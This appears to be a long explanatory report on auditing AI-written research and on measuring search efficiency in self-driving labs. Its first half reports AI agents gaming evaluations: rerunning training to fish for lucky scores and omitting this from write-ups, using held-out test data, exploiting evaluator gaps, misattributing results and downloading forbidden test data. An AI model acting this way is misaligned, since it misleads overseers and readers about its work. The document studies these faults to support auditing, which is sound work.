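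The tests covered only two systems, both using models that are now old, so newer agents may behave differently. But they still don't seem to keep test data separate reliably. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge found that agents had used held-out data during development in 23 of the 135 papers, including one by GPT-6 Astra.

### Why the best of many looks too good

Selection after the fact can mislead even when every individual score is correct. Suppose a system tries 20 methods that would all be right 80% of the time on new examples. It tests each one on 1,000 examples, the size of the test sets in the benchmark experiment. By chance, some methods will get slightly more than 800 right and others slightly fewer. The typical size of this variation is the standard error:

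√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points

For 20 independent scores, the highest is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. That is about 2.4 points, so the best method will appear to have an accuracy of 82.4%. The more methods the system tries, the larger the effect:

| Methods tried | True accuracy of each | Average score of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80.0% |
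| 8 | 80% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 80% | 82.4% |
| 100 | 80% | 83.2% |

A paper that reports only the best-scoring of the 20 methods would show a gain of 2.4 points over an 80% baseline, although that method is no better than the baseline. Its expected score on 1,000 new examples would be 80%. The chance that at least one of the 20 methods scores 81% or more is over 99%, so a system that keeps trying methods will almost certainly find an apparent improvement.

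In practice, the effect is usually smaller, because methods tested on the same examples tend to get the same ones wrong. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, for example, the average gain from picking the best of 20 falls from 2.4 points to 1.7. A larger test set also reduces the gain, to about 0.7 points with 10,000 examples and independent scores. The usual remedy is to choose the best method on the validation data and run only that method on the test data. This keeps the selection from inflating the test score, though the chosen method's validation score will still be too high.

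The same thing happens when a system runs one method many times and reports the best run, because training involves random choices. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes two agents that did this. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way of training language models, and compared the results with those of a method that people had recently published and the agents had not seen.

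Both agents struggled to improve on the baseline and repeatedly ran almost identical training, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. After Owen and Bye removed the gains from these reruns and allowed for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Claude Fable 5's method achieved no improvement. Claude Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them in its own.

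### Mistakes, unsupported claims and deception

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers that failed on integrity as not honest, which is too strong for many of them. An agent may make a false statement by honest mistake, with some reason to believe it, or as deception, knowing that it would mislead. Readers can often tell from the paper, code and results that a claim is unsupported, but they can seldom tell whether the agent was mistaken or deceptive.

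Trace logs can sometimes help distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate misreporting. Claude Fable 5 reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete when four were missing. This looks like an honest mistake, because the log shows how the agent's faulty checking program produced that figure. The agent should have checked more carefully, but nothing in the log suggests that it knew runs were missing.

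Another way to tell carelessness from deception is to check whether the errors help the agent. Careless errors should make its results look worse about as often as better, while deceptive ones should mostly make them look better. The metric test used this approach, and Agent Laboratory kept choosing the first measure on the list even when that lowered its score, which points to carelessness. Nobody has reported a similar count for the misattributed numbers. It would be useful because if nearly all 47 cases favoured the agent's own method, that could point to deception.

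Choosing experiments by their test scores helps the system but is not necessarily deception. In both systems that Luo and colleagues tested, the part that picks the best experiment receives the test scores along with everything else. A developer could prevent much of the problem by withholding the scores from that part.

The reruns that Owen and Bye found are the strongest evidence of deception in these studies. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). In the logs, both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores, yet neither properly disclosed them in its write-up. Most researchers would call it misconduct if a human colleague wrote such a note and then left the reruns out of the paper.

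Owen and Bye are more cautious and leave open whether the agents were cheating on purpose, confused or behaving incoherently. One reason for caution is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out. Another is that an agent may write its paper many hours after a decision, without the earlier note in view. But the agents did write down what was wrong with the reruns, so ignorance is not a good explanation for running them.

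These errors need different remedies. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into their papers directly from the result files instead of retyping them, which they expect would remove most of the misattribution they found. This would not stop agents from reporting the best score from many runs, because that score is a real result and a program would copy it correctly.

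## Auditing papers against their code and logs

Comparing a paper with its code, results and logs can expose many of these errors, and several research groups have built programs that automate part of this comparison. Google researchers developed one such audit together with a research system designed to pass it. Google Research presented both in July 2026, calling the system the Science One Framework. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *ScientistOne*, which uses the system's earlier name.

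### Google's four checks

The audit takes a finished paper, its code and its list of references, and checks four things:

1. The score. The auditors rerun the submitted code on the benchmark's own evaluator and compare the result with the number in the paper. Some evaluators give slightly different scores each time, so the auditors run each one five times and allow a difference of 1%, or three standard deviations if that is larger.

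2. The task. Language models read the code and vote on whether it solves the stated problem. Code fails if it exploits a weakness in the evaluator or contains the answers to known test cases.

3. The references. A program looks up every reference in databases such as Semantic Scholar and Crossref. A language model then examines the near matches, such as a real identifier attached to an invented description.

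4. The method. Language models read the paper's method section beside the code and vote on whether both describe the same algorithm. A paper may leave out details, but it fails if it describes a fundamentally different procedure.

Meng and colleagues applied these checks to 75 papers. Five systems each wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as cutting the cost of sending data across cloud networks. All five ran on the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

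| System | Score reproduced | Broke the task's rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science One Framework | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

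(The score check covers only four of the five problems, because the score on the other one depends partly on the speed of the computer.)

Google's headline figure is that the other systems invented up to 21% of their references, but that is the rate for DeepScientist alone. Together, the four systems invented 66 of 778 references, or 8.5%. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote references from the language model's memory, while the other three systems retrieved them from databases. AutoResearchClaw's three invented references are the same entry repeated in three papers. The entry refers to a real paper, but a reading list supplied by the system's developers gave it the wrong title. Looking up a reference confirms that the cited work exists but doesn't check whether it supports the claim.

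The score check exposed a fault like the misattribution that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. The AI Scientist-v2 failed the check seven times, and in four of those cases it reported a score from a different experiment in its search tree. One paper gave 25.39, the score of an ablation, but the submitted solution scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but in one of the four papers the wrong number was less favourable than the right one, which suggests that carelessness played a part.

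A reported score can fail an audit without being false. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed helper files that were missing when the auditors ran them, so the auditors could not confirm their scores. Other reported scores were clearly wrong. For example, on a problem scored from 0 to 1, AutoResearchClaw mistakenly reported an internal measure, 1,538,006.69, as its score.

A paper can also report a nearly correct score but misdescribe the method that produced it. One AutoResearchClaw paper on scheduling transactions reported a score of 3,311, and the reruns averaged 3,214. The paper described a method called STAR that saved time by estimating the cost of each schedule, but the code contained no such estimate and ran the full simulation at every step.

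### Google's system under its own audit

The Science One Framework keeps a record of where each claim comes from. It retrieves its references from Semantic Scholar and reads up to 100 papers on a topic, then tries several solutions in parallel and develops the ones that score best. When it writes the paper, it tags each factual claim with a source, such as a line in the experiment log. A program compares the claim with that line, and language models check for exaggeration and rewrite or remove what the evidence does not support.

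Of 639 numbers in the system's 15 papers, 627 matched the log line they cited. Checking a number against one cited line is much stricter than searching all of an agent's files for it. But the check accepts any number within 5% of the logged value, so a logged accuracy of 80% could be reported as 83% and pass.

Meng and colleagues built this system, designed the audit, and adapted the rival systems to the five problems. A system is likely to do well on checks its developers had in mind while building it, and the rivals lacked that advantage. The AI Scientist-v2 was also badly suited to the problems because it was designed to train neural networks, so the team had to rewrite its goals and prompts. They attribute most of its rule violations to this mismatch and advise against comparing it with the other systems on the task and method checks.

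As precautions, the researchers gave the competing systems generous budgets and had people confirm every failure on the score, task and reference checks. The faults found by those three checks are therefore real, but nobody measured how many the audit missed.

At least one of the missed faults was in Google's own system, the Science One Framework. One problem is to arrange a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. The evaluator counts rows and characters but does not check that values stay in their columns, and three systems exploited this gap. Most of the five judges flagged AI-Researcher's code, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged the Science One Framework's, so the table of audit results counts only AI-Researcher's violation. Meng and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. By their own account, the Science One Framework broke the rules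 in at least one of 15 papers.

Google is less careful in its July post, where it criticises the rival systems for describing "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" when their code was a simple heuristic. In the full results, that phrase comes from the one Science One paper that failed the method check.

The evidence on references is the most convincing, because anyone can look them up and a system that retrieves references has less need to invent them. The evidence from the other checks would be more convincing if a team with no system in the contest ran the audit.

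### ReAgent: reading the code and running it

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an auditor called ReAgent on 188 reports and code repositories from AutoSOTA, the system that tunes published methods. They had not built AutoSOTA themselves.

ReAgent turns each claim in a report into a structured record of the method, data, settings and result. A review agent searches the code for the parts that should implement the claim and notes anything missing or different. It then plans an experiment to test the result, and a second agent runs the experiment. The second agent may repair a file path or install missing software, but it may not change the method. ReAgent labels each result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

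The "blocked" label prevents some false accusations. One report gave an image quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent obtained only 30.66. The reported score may have been right, because the difference arose from a file that should have held a trained model but contained a web page, which kept ReAgent from running the full experiment.

Shen and colleagues set aside 92 of the 188 repositories, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Three of the researchers checked the remaining 96 by hand, using Claude models to flag possible faults. Twenty-eight had at least one fault in their code, most often test data that leaked into training or an algorithm that differed substantially from its description.

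Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but eight of those, about a quarter, had faults in the code that a rerun alone would have missed. The same thing happens in published social science. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, reports a World Bank audit of 110 economics and political science articles. The auditors found substantive coding errors in 26, although 85% of the articles were reproducible.

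ReAgent agreed with the human auditors about both the code and the results for 68 of the 96 repositories, or 71%. Codex, a general coding agent from OpenAI, agreed with them for 35% when using the same underlying model. ReAgent's published accuracy on faults in the code implies that it flagged 39 repositories, catching 23 of the 28 faulty ones and raising 16 false alarms. That makes it right about the code for 78% of the repositories, compared with 71% for an auditor that never flagged anything. ReAgent is therefore not reliable enough to reject a paper by itself, but it could save work, because a person who inspected only the 39 flagged repositories would find most of the faulty ones.

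### Audit agents in DiscoveryAgent

ReAgent examines finished work, whereas *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scientists can audit during the research. The system works on one hypothesis per round, and between rounds a scientist can choose or rewrite the next hypothesis. It saves every action, along with the code and data at that moment. A separate audit agent can search these records, answer questions about them and rerun an analysis.

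In one project, the system was building a model to predict how mutations affect proteins. An audit agent found that some of the system's stored predictions came from a download of the test data, which it had been instructed to avoid. The researchers blocked access to the data and restarted from the state saved at the end of round five. If they had had only a final paper, they might never have found the download, and they would have had no clean state to restart from.

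Queen and colleagues also tested the auditors on planted errors by altering 25 of 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report to make the results look better. They scored the auditors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors found with the share of accusations that are correct. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with the report alone. An auditor that called all 50 claims false would score 0.67.

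Records also have to be easy to search. The same model did worse on the records of two other systems. In one report, the researchers had raised a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they consulted pointed to another file for the true value.

A small trial tested whether audit agents help people find errors in papers. Eight participants had an hour to check a paper that DiscoveryAgent had written and the researchers had corrupted. Four received the paper and code, and the other four also received the saved records and an audit agent.

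| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
| Errors reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

Queen and colleagues summarise this as 14 times as many valid errors. The benefit is probably real, but the ratio would have halved if the first group had found one more planted error. The second group had both the audit agent and the records, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Some planted errors may have contradicted only the logs, which the first group never received. Reports that matched no planted error may also have been right, since the original paper could have contained errors of its own.

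### The case for demanding logs

Luo and colleagues also tested how much logs and code help an auditor detect the four faults from their controlled tests. For each fault, they assembled 200 examples, half of which contained it. A language model classified each example as having the fault or not, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code together.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
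|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects caught | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the model was about as accurate as guessing, which would give 50% correct verdicts. Adding the logs and code helped most in detecting leaked test data, where accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. The experiment added both at once, so these results do not show how much each contributed.

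The figures are also old, since the model was a May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and automated error detection has improved quickly since then. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested models on papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About 18 months later, in July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in a test with one error per paper. That figure does not include false alarms, which the study measured with a different model.

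Stronger models still need logs to audit a paper. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of 2026, failed on DiscoveryAgent's report without the records. If a paper gives the best of 20 runs and leaves out the other 19, no reader can tell from the paper alone how many runs there were.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Few developers currently release enough to meet this requirement. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% with the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so running the code again with the same seed should repeat them. Ding and colleagues regard their counts as rough, though their two readers agreed more often about released materials than about autonomy or novelty.

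Requiring logs would not stop an author determined to cheat, because authors who keep their own logs can alter them. Luo and colleagues altered logs to match the leaks they planted in existing projects. To guard against this, a conference could ask authors to run their agents on a service that stores the logs independently, or it could rerun a random sample of the experiments. Even unaltered logs are less useful if the data are missing, as they were for many of the AutoSOTA repositories.

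### How accurate are automated reviewers?

Most automated reviewers read only the paper. Lu and colleagues tested The AI Scientist's reviewer on papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2025, after the cutoff for its model's training data. The reviewer accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those the conference had accepted.

Human reviewers were stricter than the Automated Reviewer, which was lenient. In a study of the 2021 NeurIPS conference, they accepted 17% of the papers that other reviewers had rejected and rejected 52% of those that others had accepted. Lu and colleagues compare the two using balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. Both score about 66%, but the difference in strictness matters a great deal when most submissions are poor.

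Suppose 1,000 papers arrive and 100 of them deserve acceptance. At the Automated Reviewer's error rates, the result is:

| | Deserve acceptance | Do not deserve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 83 | 468 | 551 |
| Rejected | 17 | 432 | 449 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 551 accepted papers, 83 (15%) are good. If papers were picked at random, 10% would be good. Human reviewers with the NeurIPS error rates would accept 48 good papers and 153 bad ones, so 24% of their selection would be good. However, they would reject more than half of the good papers.

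The Automated Reviewer's rejections are more useful than its acceptances. Of the 449 papers it rejects, 96% are bad, so a conference could use it to remove weak papers before people read the rest. The share of good papers among those it accepts also depends on the quality of the submissions. In Lu and colleagues' test, the conference had accepted about 44% of all the papers and about 56% of those the Automated Reviewer accepted. An automated system that produces thousands of weak papers would lower that second share.

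The example assumes that somebody knows which papers deserve acceptance, but Lu and colleagues had only conference decisions. The NeurIPS figures show how often reviewers disagree, and a conference may accept a false result or reject a true one for being dull. A machine that copied a conference's decisions perfectly would also copy those mistakes.

Automated decisions also depend on details unrelated to the paper. Torres reports that one change to the prompt more than quadrupled acceptances for the same set of published papers. In a separate benchmark with 357 planted errors, the share detected differed by 50 percentage points depending on the language model used.

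### When agents check each other

A much larger experiment compared agents that only read papers with agents that also used the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv. For 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories posted studies to a shared server, discussed them and reviewed each other's work. People supplied the computers, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies were about small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

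One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. Its referees read only the text of the papers. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, treating a disclosed weakness much like a hidden one. All 21 text-only judges that the researchers tested also failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled.

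When the referees stopped during an outage, the agent editing the journal read the code of three waiting papers. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answers, another received the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent inspected its own paper and found leaked answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent withdrew the paper.

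Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the stored data. Criticisms that the referees had called major overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, compared with 24 of 120 for minor ones. Severity was therefore a useful guide, but an author who accepted every major criticism without testing it would have abandoned many sound results.

The agents were good at checking numbers against files and claims against code, but much worse at interpreting the numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. This is a basic statistical error, since a small study can easily miss a real effect, and recomputing the numbers would not reveal the error. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier notes that agents built on the same models shared blind spots.

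Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as rigorous but still in need of human guidance. The evidence for rigour is weak. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with papers by people and rated the agents' work about two points higher out of 10 for experimental rigour. The models read only the text, as did the journal's referees, who were unreliable for that reason. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replication.

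The evidence on novelty is stronger, but the comparison is not quite fair. In continual learning, the study of how models learn new things without forgetting old ones, 20% of the agents' studies introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 90% of papers by people. The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour new ideas, while the agents' studies had not gone through any such selection.

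### Faithful reports of bad experiments

These audits compare a paper with its own records, so they cannot establish that the experiment was good. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a study's code and report can agree perfectly even when the study rests on false assumptions or is poorly designed.

Suppose an agent spends a week tuning its new method, runs the established method once with default settings, and reports all of this accurately. The new method scores 5% higher, and auditors who rerun the code get the same two scores. The code also solves the stated task, the references exist, and the paper's description matches the code, so the paper passes all four of Google's checks, even though the established method might have scored higher with a week of tuning.

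## Measuring the efficiency of a search

An unfair comparison can make a search look more efficient than it is. A search is efficient only relative to a goal, a budget and a baseline, and changing any of these can make its apparent advantage several times larger or smaller.

*Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning* (Rohr, Stein and colleagues, 2020) showed that how much a learning algorithm speeds up a search depends on the goal. The study compared learning algorithms with random selection on four sets of catalyst data. When the goal was to find all the good catalysts, some algorithms were up to 20 times faster than random selection. Finding any one good catalyst was hard to speed up, because a model needs 10 to 100 results before its predictions are reliable, and random selection has a fair chance of success by then. When the goal was to predict the activity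 of every catalyst, the algorithms were generally no faster than random selection.

A search's budget can be a number of experiments, a sum of money or a length of time. For language models, it is often a number of tokens. Suppose a guided search needs 12 experiments and runs one a day, because it uses each result to choose the next. A random search needs 69, but they all fit on one 96-well plate and finish in a day. The guided search uses far fewer experiments but takes 12 times as long.

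### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any advantage a method has on one class of problems comes with a disadvantage on another. Averaged over all possible problems, every method does equally well, including random sampling. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- There are finitely many candidates and possible scores.
- The method never tests the same candidate twice.
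- Only the observed scores count, not the time spent on choosing candidates.
- Every way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely.

A small example shows why all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. If there are three candidates, each either good or bad, there are eight possible problems. The first candidate a method tests is good in four of them. The second candidate it tests is good in two of the other four. Every method therefore finds a good candidate within two tests in six of the eight problems. The first result doesn't help a method choose the second test, because it carries no information about the remaining candidates.

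The fourth assumption rarely holds for real problems. Suppose a chemist can set an oven to 100 different temperatures and scores each product from 1 to 10. There are 10^100 ways to assign scores to temperatures. Fewer than one in 10^51 of these assignments give every pair of neighbouring temperatures scores within a point of each other, yet many real ovens behave this way because a degree or two seldom makes much difference. A method that exploits this can easily beat random sampling on real ovens. It does worse than random sampling on some problems where scores jump between neighbouring temperatures, but hardly anyone needs to solve those.

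The no free lunch theorem means that an efficient method must rely on some assumption about the problems it is used on, so a claim of efficiency should state that assumption. In *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the theorem, Strauss and Balasubramanian suggest that many papers would never be published if their authors had to explain how they got around it.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation usually relies on the assumption that similar conditions give similar results. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, a review, that almost all studies of self-driving laboratories used it. It works as follows:

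1. Run a few initial experiments, chosen at random or spread evenly over the search space.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. The usual choice, a Gaussian process, gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every untried set of conditions. The uncertainty is small near conditions already tested and grows with distance from them.
3. Use the predictions and uncertainties to score every untried set of conditions.
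4. Run the experiment with the highest score.
5. Add the result to the data, refit the model and repeat until the budget runs out.

According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), the most common score is expected improvement. The improvement is the amount by which a new result beats the best so far, or zero if it doesn't beat it. Its average over all the results the model considers possible has a simple formula, which *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives as:

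EI = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − best) / σ

Here μ is the predicted value and σ is its uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation. Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%, and the chemist can try either of two new sets of conditions:

| Conditions | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (σ) | Chance of beating 70% | Expected improvement |
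|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 1 | 98% | 2.0 |
| B | 66% | 10 | 34% | 2.3 |

The method picks B because its gain could be large, even though B has only a one in three chance of beating the current best. A is almost certain to beat it, but only by a small amount. If B fails, the model's uncertainty about conditions like B falls and so do their scores, so the method may well pick A next.

A model-guided search needs more experiments when results change sharply between similar conditions. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the number needed rose linearly with the steepness of the function. Random sampling did even worse on steep functions, so guidance helped more there. But if only one combination works and the results for similar combinations don't indicate where it is, the search can find it only by chance.

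### Acceleration and enhancement factors

Researchers commonly compare a guided search with a baseline in two ways. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the baseline needs to reach a target, divided by the number the guided search needs. The enhancement factor is the best result of the guided search, divided by the baseline's best result after the same number of experiments.

The enhancement factor is flawed because it depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the guided search reaches a score of 3 and the baseline reaches 2, for a factor of 1.5. If the researchers add 10 to every result, the factor falls to 13/12, or about 1.08, although both searches ran the same experiments. Converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin has the same effect, because it adds 273.15 to every value. The acceleration factor does not change, provided the researchers shift the target by the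 same amount as the results.

The enhancement factor also has a maximum that depends on the problem. A single random experiment typically gives the median result, so the enhancement factor cannot exceed the best possible result divided by the median. Three studies of the toughness of a structure called a crossed barrel reported enhancement factors of only 1.1 to 1.2. In one of them, the guided search still had an acceleration factor of 18 against a grid of designs, so even a small gain in toughness can take many experiments to find without guidance.

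Some researchers instead compare the number of good candidates each search finds and also call this ratio an enhancement factor. Adesiji and colleagues found values of up to 23 for this version, compared with 1 to 2 for the version based on the best result. In the studies they reviewed, enhancement typically peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 for a problem with four variables, then declined as random sampling caught up.

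The acceleration factor depends on the target, and a researcher who sees both curves before choosing the target can pick the one where the gap between them is widest. The baseline may also never reach the target, in which case the comparison gives only a lower limit on the acceleration factor. In one search for gold nanoparticles with particular optical properties, 30 random experiments failed to meet the last of four objectives.

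### How well random sampling does

The expected result of random sampling can be calculated exactly if the distribution of results is known. Let F(y) be the share of the search space with results no better than y. One random experiment gives a result no better than y with probability F(y), so n independent experiments all do so with probability F(y)^n. The median best result is the value that the search has an even chance of exceeding:

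F(y)^n = 1/2, so F(y) = 2^(−1/n)

For one experiment, this gives 0.5, the median of the search space. For ten it gives 0.933, so the best of ten random experiments typically falls just inside the top 7%. For 69 it gives 0.990, so an even chance of hitting a target in the top 1% takes 69 random experiments. For a target in the top 0.1%, it takes 693.

If a guided search typically reaches the top 1% in 12 experiments and a random search in 69, the acceleration factor is 69/12, or 5.75. If the count left out 30 earlier experiments that the researchers ran to give the model data, the guided search really took 42, and the factor falls to 69/42, or about 1.6. If those 30 were random, they also had a 26% chance of reaching the top 1% themselves.

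Leaving out the set-up experiments can be reasonable if other searches use them too. If ten similar searches share 30 set-up experiments, the set-up adds only three experiments to each search, and the factor is 69/15, or 4.6. A laboratory that runs only one search has to count all 30.

A comparison of two searches should also use the same kind of average for both. Random sampling needs 69 experiments for an even chance of reaching the top 1%, but its mean is 100 because a few unlucky searches run very long. Dividing that mean by the guided search's typical 12 would mix two kinds of average and give a factor of 8.3.

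### Reported factors in self-driving laboratories

Adesiji and colleagues examined 111 studies of self-driving laboratories and found that only about 40% reported any direct benchmark. They list 33 acceleration factors from 23 papers, ranging from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. They conclude that self-driving laboratories reach top results "on average six times faster than random sampling".

Only 19 of the 33 factors compare a guided search with random sampling. Grouping the table's entries by baseline gives:

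| Baseline | Factors | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 19 | 2 to 100 | 5 |
| Grid or Latin hypercube | 6 | 2.5 to 61 | 35 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 1.4 to 20 | 6.5 |
| Human | 2 | 1.3 and 1.3 | 1.3 |

The median against random sampling is 5, close to the summary figure of 6, but results differ widely between baselines, which a single figure doesn't show. One of the two human comparisons is between random search and a human, so it involves no guided search.

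A grid tests every combination of evenly spaced values of each variable. With four variables, five values of each make 625 combinations and ten values make 10,000. If the baseline count is the size of the whole grid, going from five values to ten can make the same guided search look up to 16 times better. A Latin hypercube spreads a chosen number of experiments evenly over each variable's range, and choosing a larger number can inflate the improvement factor in the same way.

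The choice of target can also change the factor. For the crossed-barrel experiments, the table gives a factor of 18 when the target is the best result from the grid and 56.25 when it is the best result from the guided search within a time limit.

One of the highest speed-up factors, 37.5, leaves out the experiments used to train the model. It comes from Smart Dope, a system that makes quantum dots, which are tiny crystals that emit light. Its developers ran 150 experiments chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads them across the range of each variable, and trained the model on the results. The guided search then beat the best of those results after four experiments, and the factor is 150 divided by 4. Counting the training data, the guided search took 154 experiments to beat a result that Latin hypercube sampling reached within 150.

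Smart Dope's result is still good evidence that the guidance worked. If the 150 experiments had been random, four more random ones would have had a 4 in 154 chance, or 2.6%, of setting a new record. An even chance would have required another 150. On that basis, the acceleration factor for the whole project is about 300/154, or 1.9.

Adesiji and colleagues also report that acceleration tends to increase with the number of variables, which they call a "blessing of dimensionality". This is plausible, because random sampling is less effective in large spaces, but the table gives it little support when random sampling is the baseline throughout. The median factor is then 5 for problems with three, four or six variables. The only comparison with ten variables has a factor of 15.

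The 60% of studies without a benchmark may include some in which guidance helped little, so the true median could be lower. Comparing laboratories by their factors is also risky. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) point out that a fast search may reflect an easy problem, and that problems with the same number of variables can differ in difficulty. They want every study to report its efficiency against a baseline along with six other measures. According to NC State's *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?*, these include the time per experiment, the precision of the results and the amount of material used.

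### Fifty chemists against an optimiser

Random sampling is a convenient baseline, but chemists don't choose their experiments at random. *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) compared Bayesian optimisation with human experts. Fifty chemists and engineers from the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and four universities played an online game. They tried to find the best yield for a palladium-catalysed reaction by choosing a base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature.

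The researchers had already run all 1,728 combinations in the laboratory. Players chose five at a time, saw the real yields and could continue for up to 20 rounds, or 100 experiments. They could use their knowledge of chemistry but could not look anything up. The researchers ran the optimiser 50 times under the same limits, starting each run with five random experiments.

The chemists' best yield in the first five experiments was, on average, about 15% higher than the optimiser's. The optimiser's average had overtaken theirs by the fifteenth experiment, and its lead was statistically significant after 25 experiments (five rounds). It usually found the best conditions within 50 experiments. Three combinations gave essentially complete yield, and random sampling would need about 357 experiments for a 50% chance of finding one of them. Relative to random sampling, the optimiser's acceleration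 factor was about seven.

Adesiji and colleagues write in their summary of the game that none of the experts found the global optimum. This understates how well the chemists did, since 28 of the 50 came within 1% of the maximum yield.

Most players also stopped before using all 100 experiments, often because they believed they had found the best conditions. Shields and colleagues calculated two limits on how well these players might have done had they continued. The optimiser was clearly better if none of them would have improved, but there was no significant difference if they would all have reached 100% yield in the next round. The researchers call both limits unrealistic, and the players' likely performance falls between them. Stopping early can also be sensible, because a chemist with a 95% yield may have better uses for the remaining budget.

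The optimiser started with no data on this reaction, but Shields and colleagues had tuned its settings on data from six other palladium-catalysed reactions. That is a fair way to prepare a method, and the chemists also had prior experience. But the count of 50 experiments excludes the tuning data, and the optimiser might need more experiments on a very different kind of reaction.

A referee in Nature's *Peer Review File* (2021) objected that the players and the optimiser started from different points, which made their progress hard to compare. Shields and colleagues also ran the optimiser from the players' first choices. This gave it a better start but made little difference later, so unequal starting points probably do not explain the optimiser's lead. The result also suggests that it would be sensible for a chemist to pick the first few experiments and the software to choose the rest.

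The same referee objected that a space of 1,728 combinations was too small, when chemists may face millions. This is a real limitation. Shields and colleagues did use the optimiser to choose new experiments for two other reactions, but the players did not compete on those. The referee also objected that a guided search is redundant if every result is already known. This misses the purpose of the game, since the researchers could not have given 50 people the same real reactions without storing the results first.

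### Old data and new experiments

Most of the benchmarks in the review also reused stored results. Of the 33 acceleration factors, 19 came from old experimental data and seven from computer models. The review's table lists the other seven as new physical experiments, although its text suggests that one of them used an existing dataset.

Replaying old data costs almost nothing, so researchers can run a search hundreds of times, and they know the best result in the dataset. But a replay differs from a new search in several ways:

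- The search can choose only combinations that somebody has already tested. A new search might find something better between them.
- Each stored result contains a fixed measurement error. Testing the same combination again returns the same number, so a lucky reading can pass for the best material.
- Nothing breaks. In a real laboratory, a pump may clog, or software may misidentify a product, as critics said of the A-Lab, and send the search in the wrong direction.
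- Researchers can try many versions of an algorithm and report the one that did best, which they could not have identified in advance.

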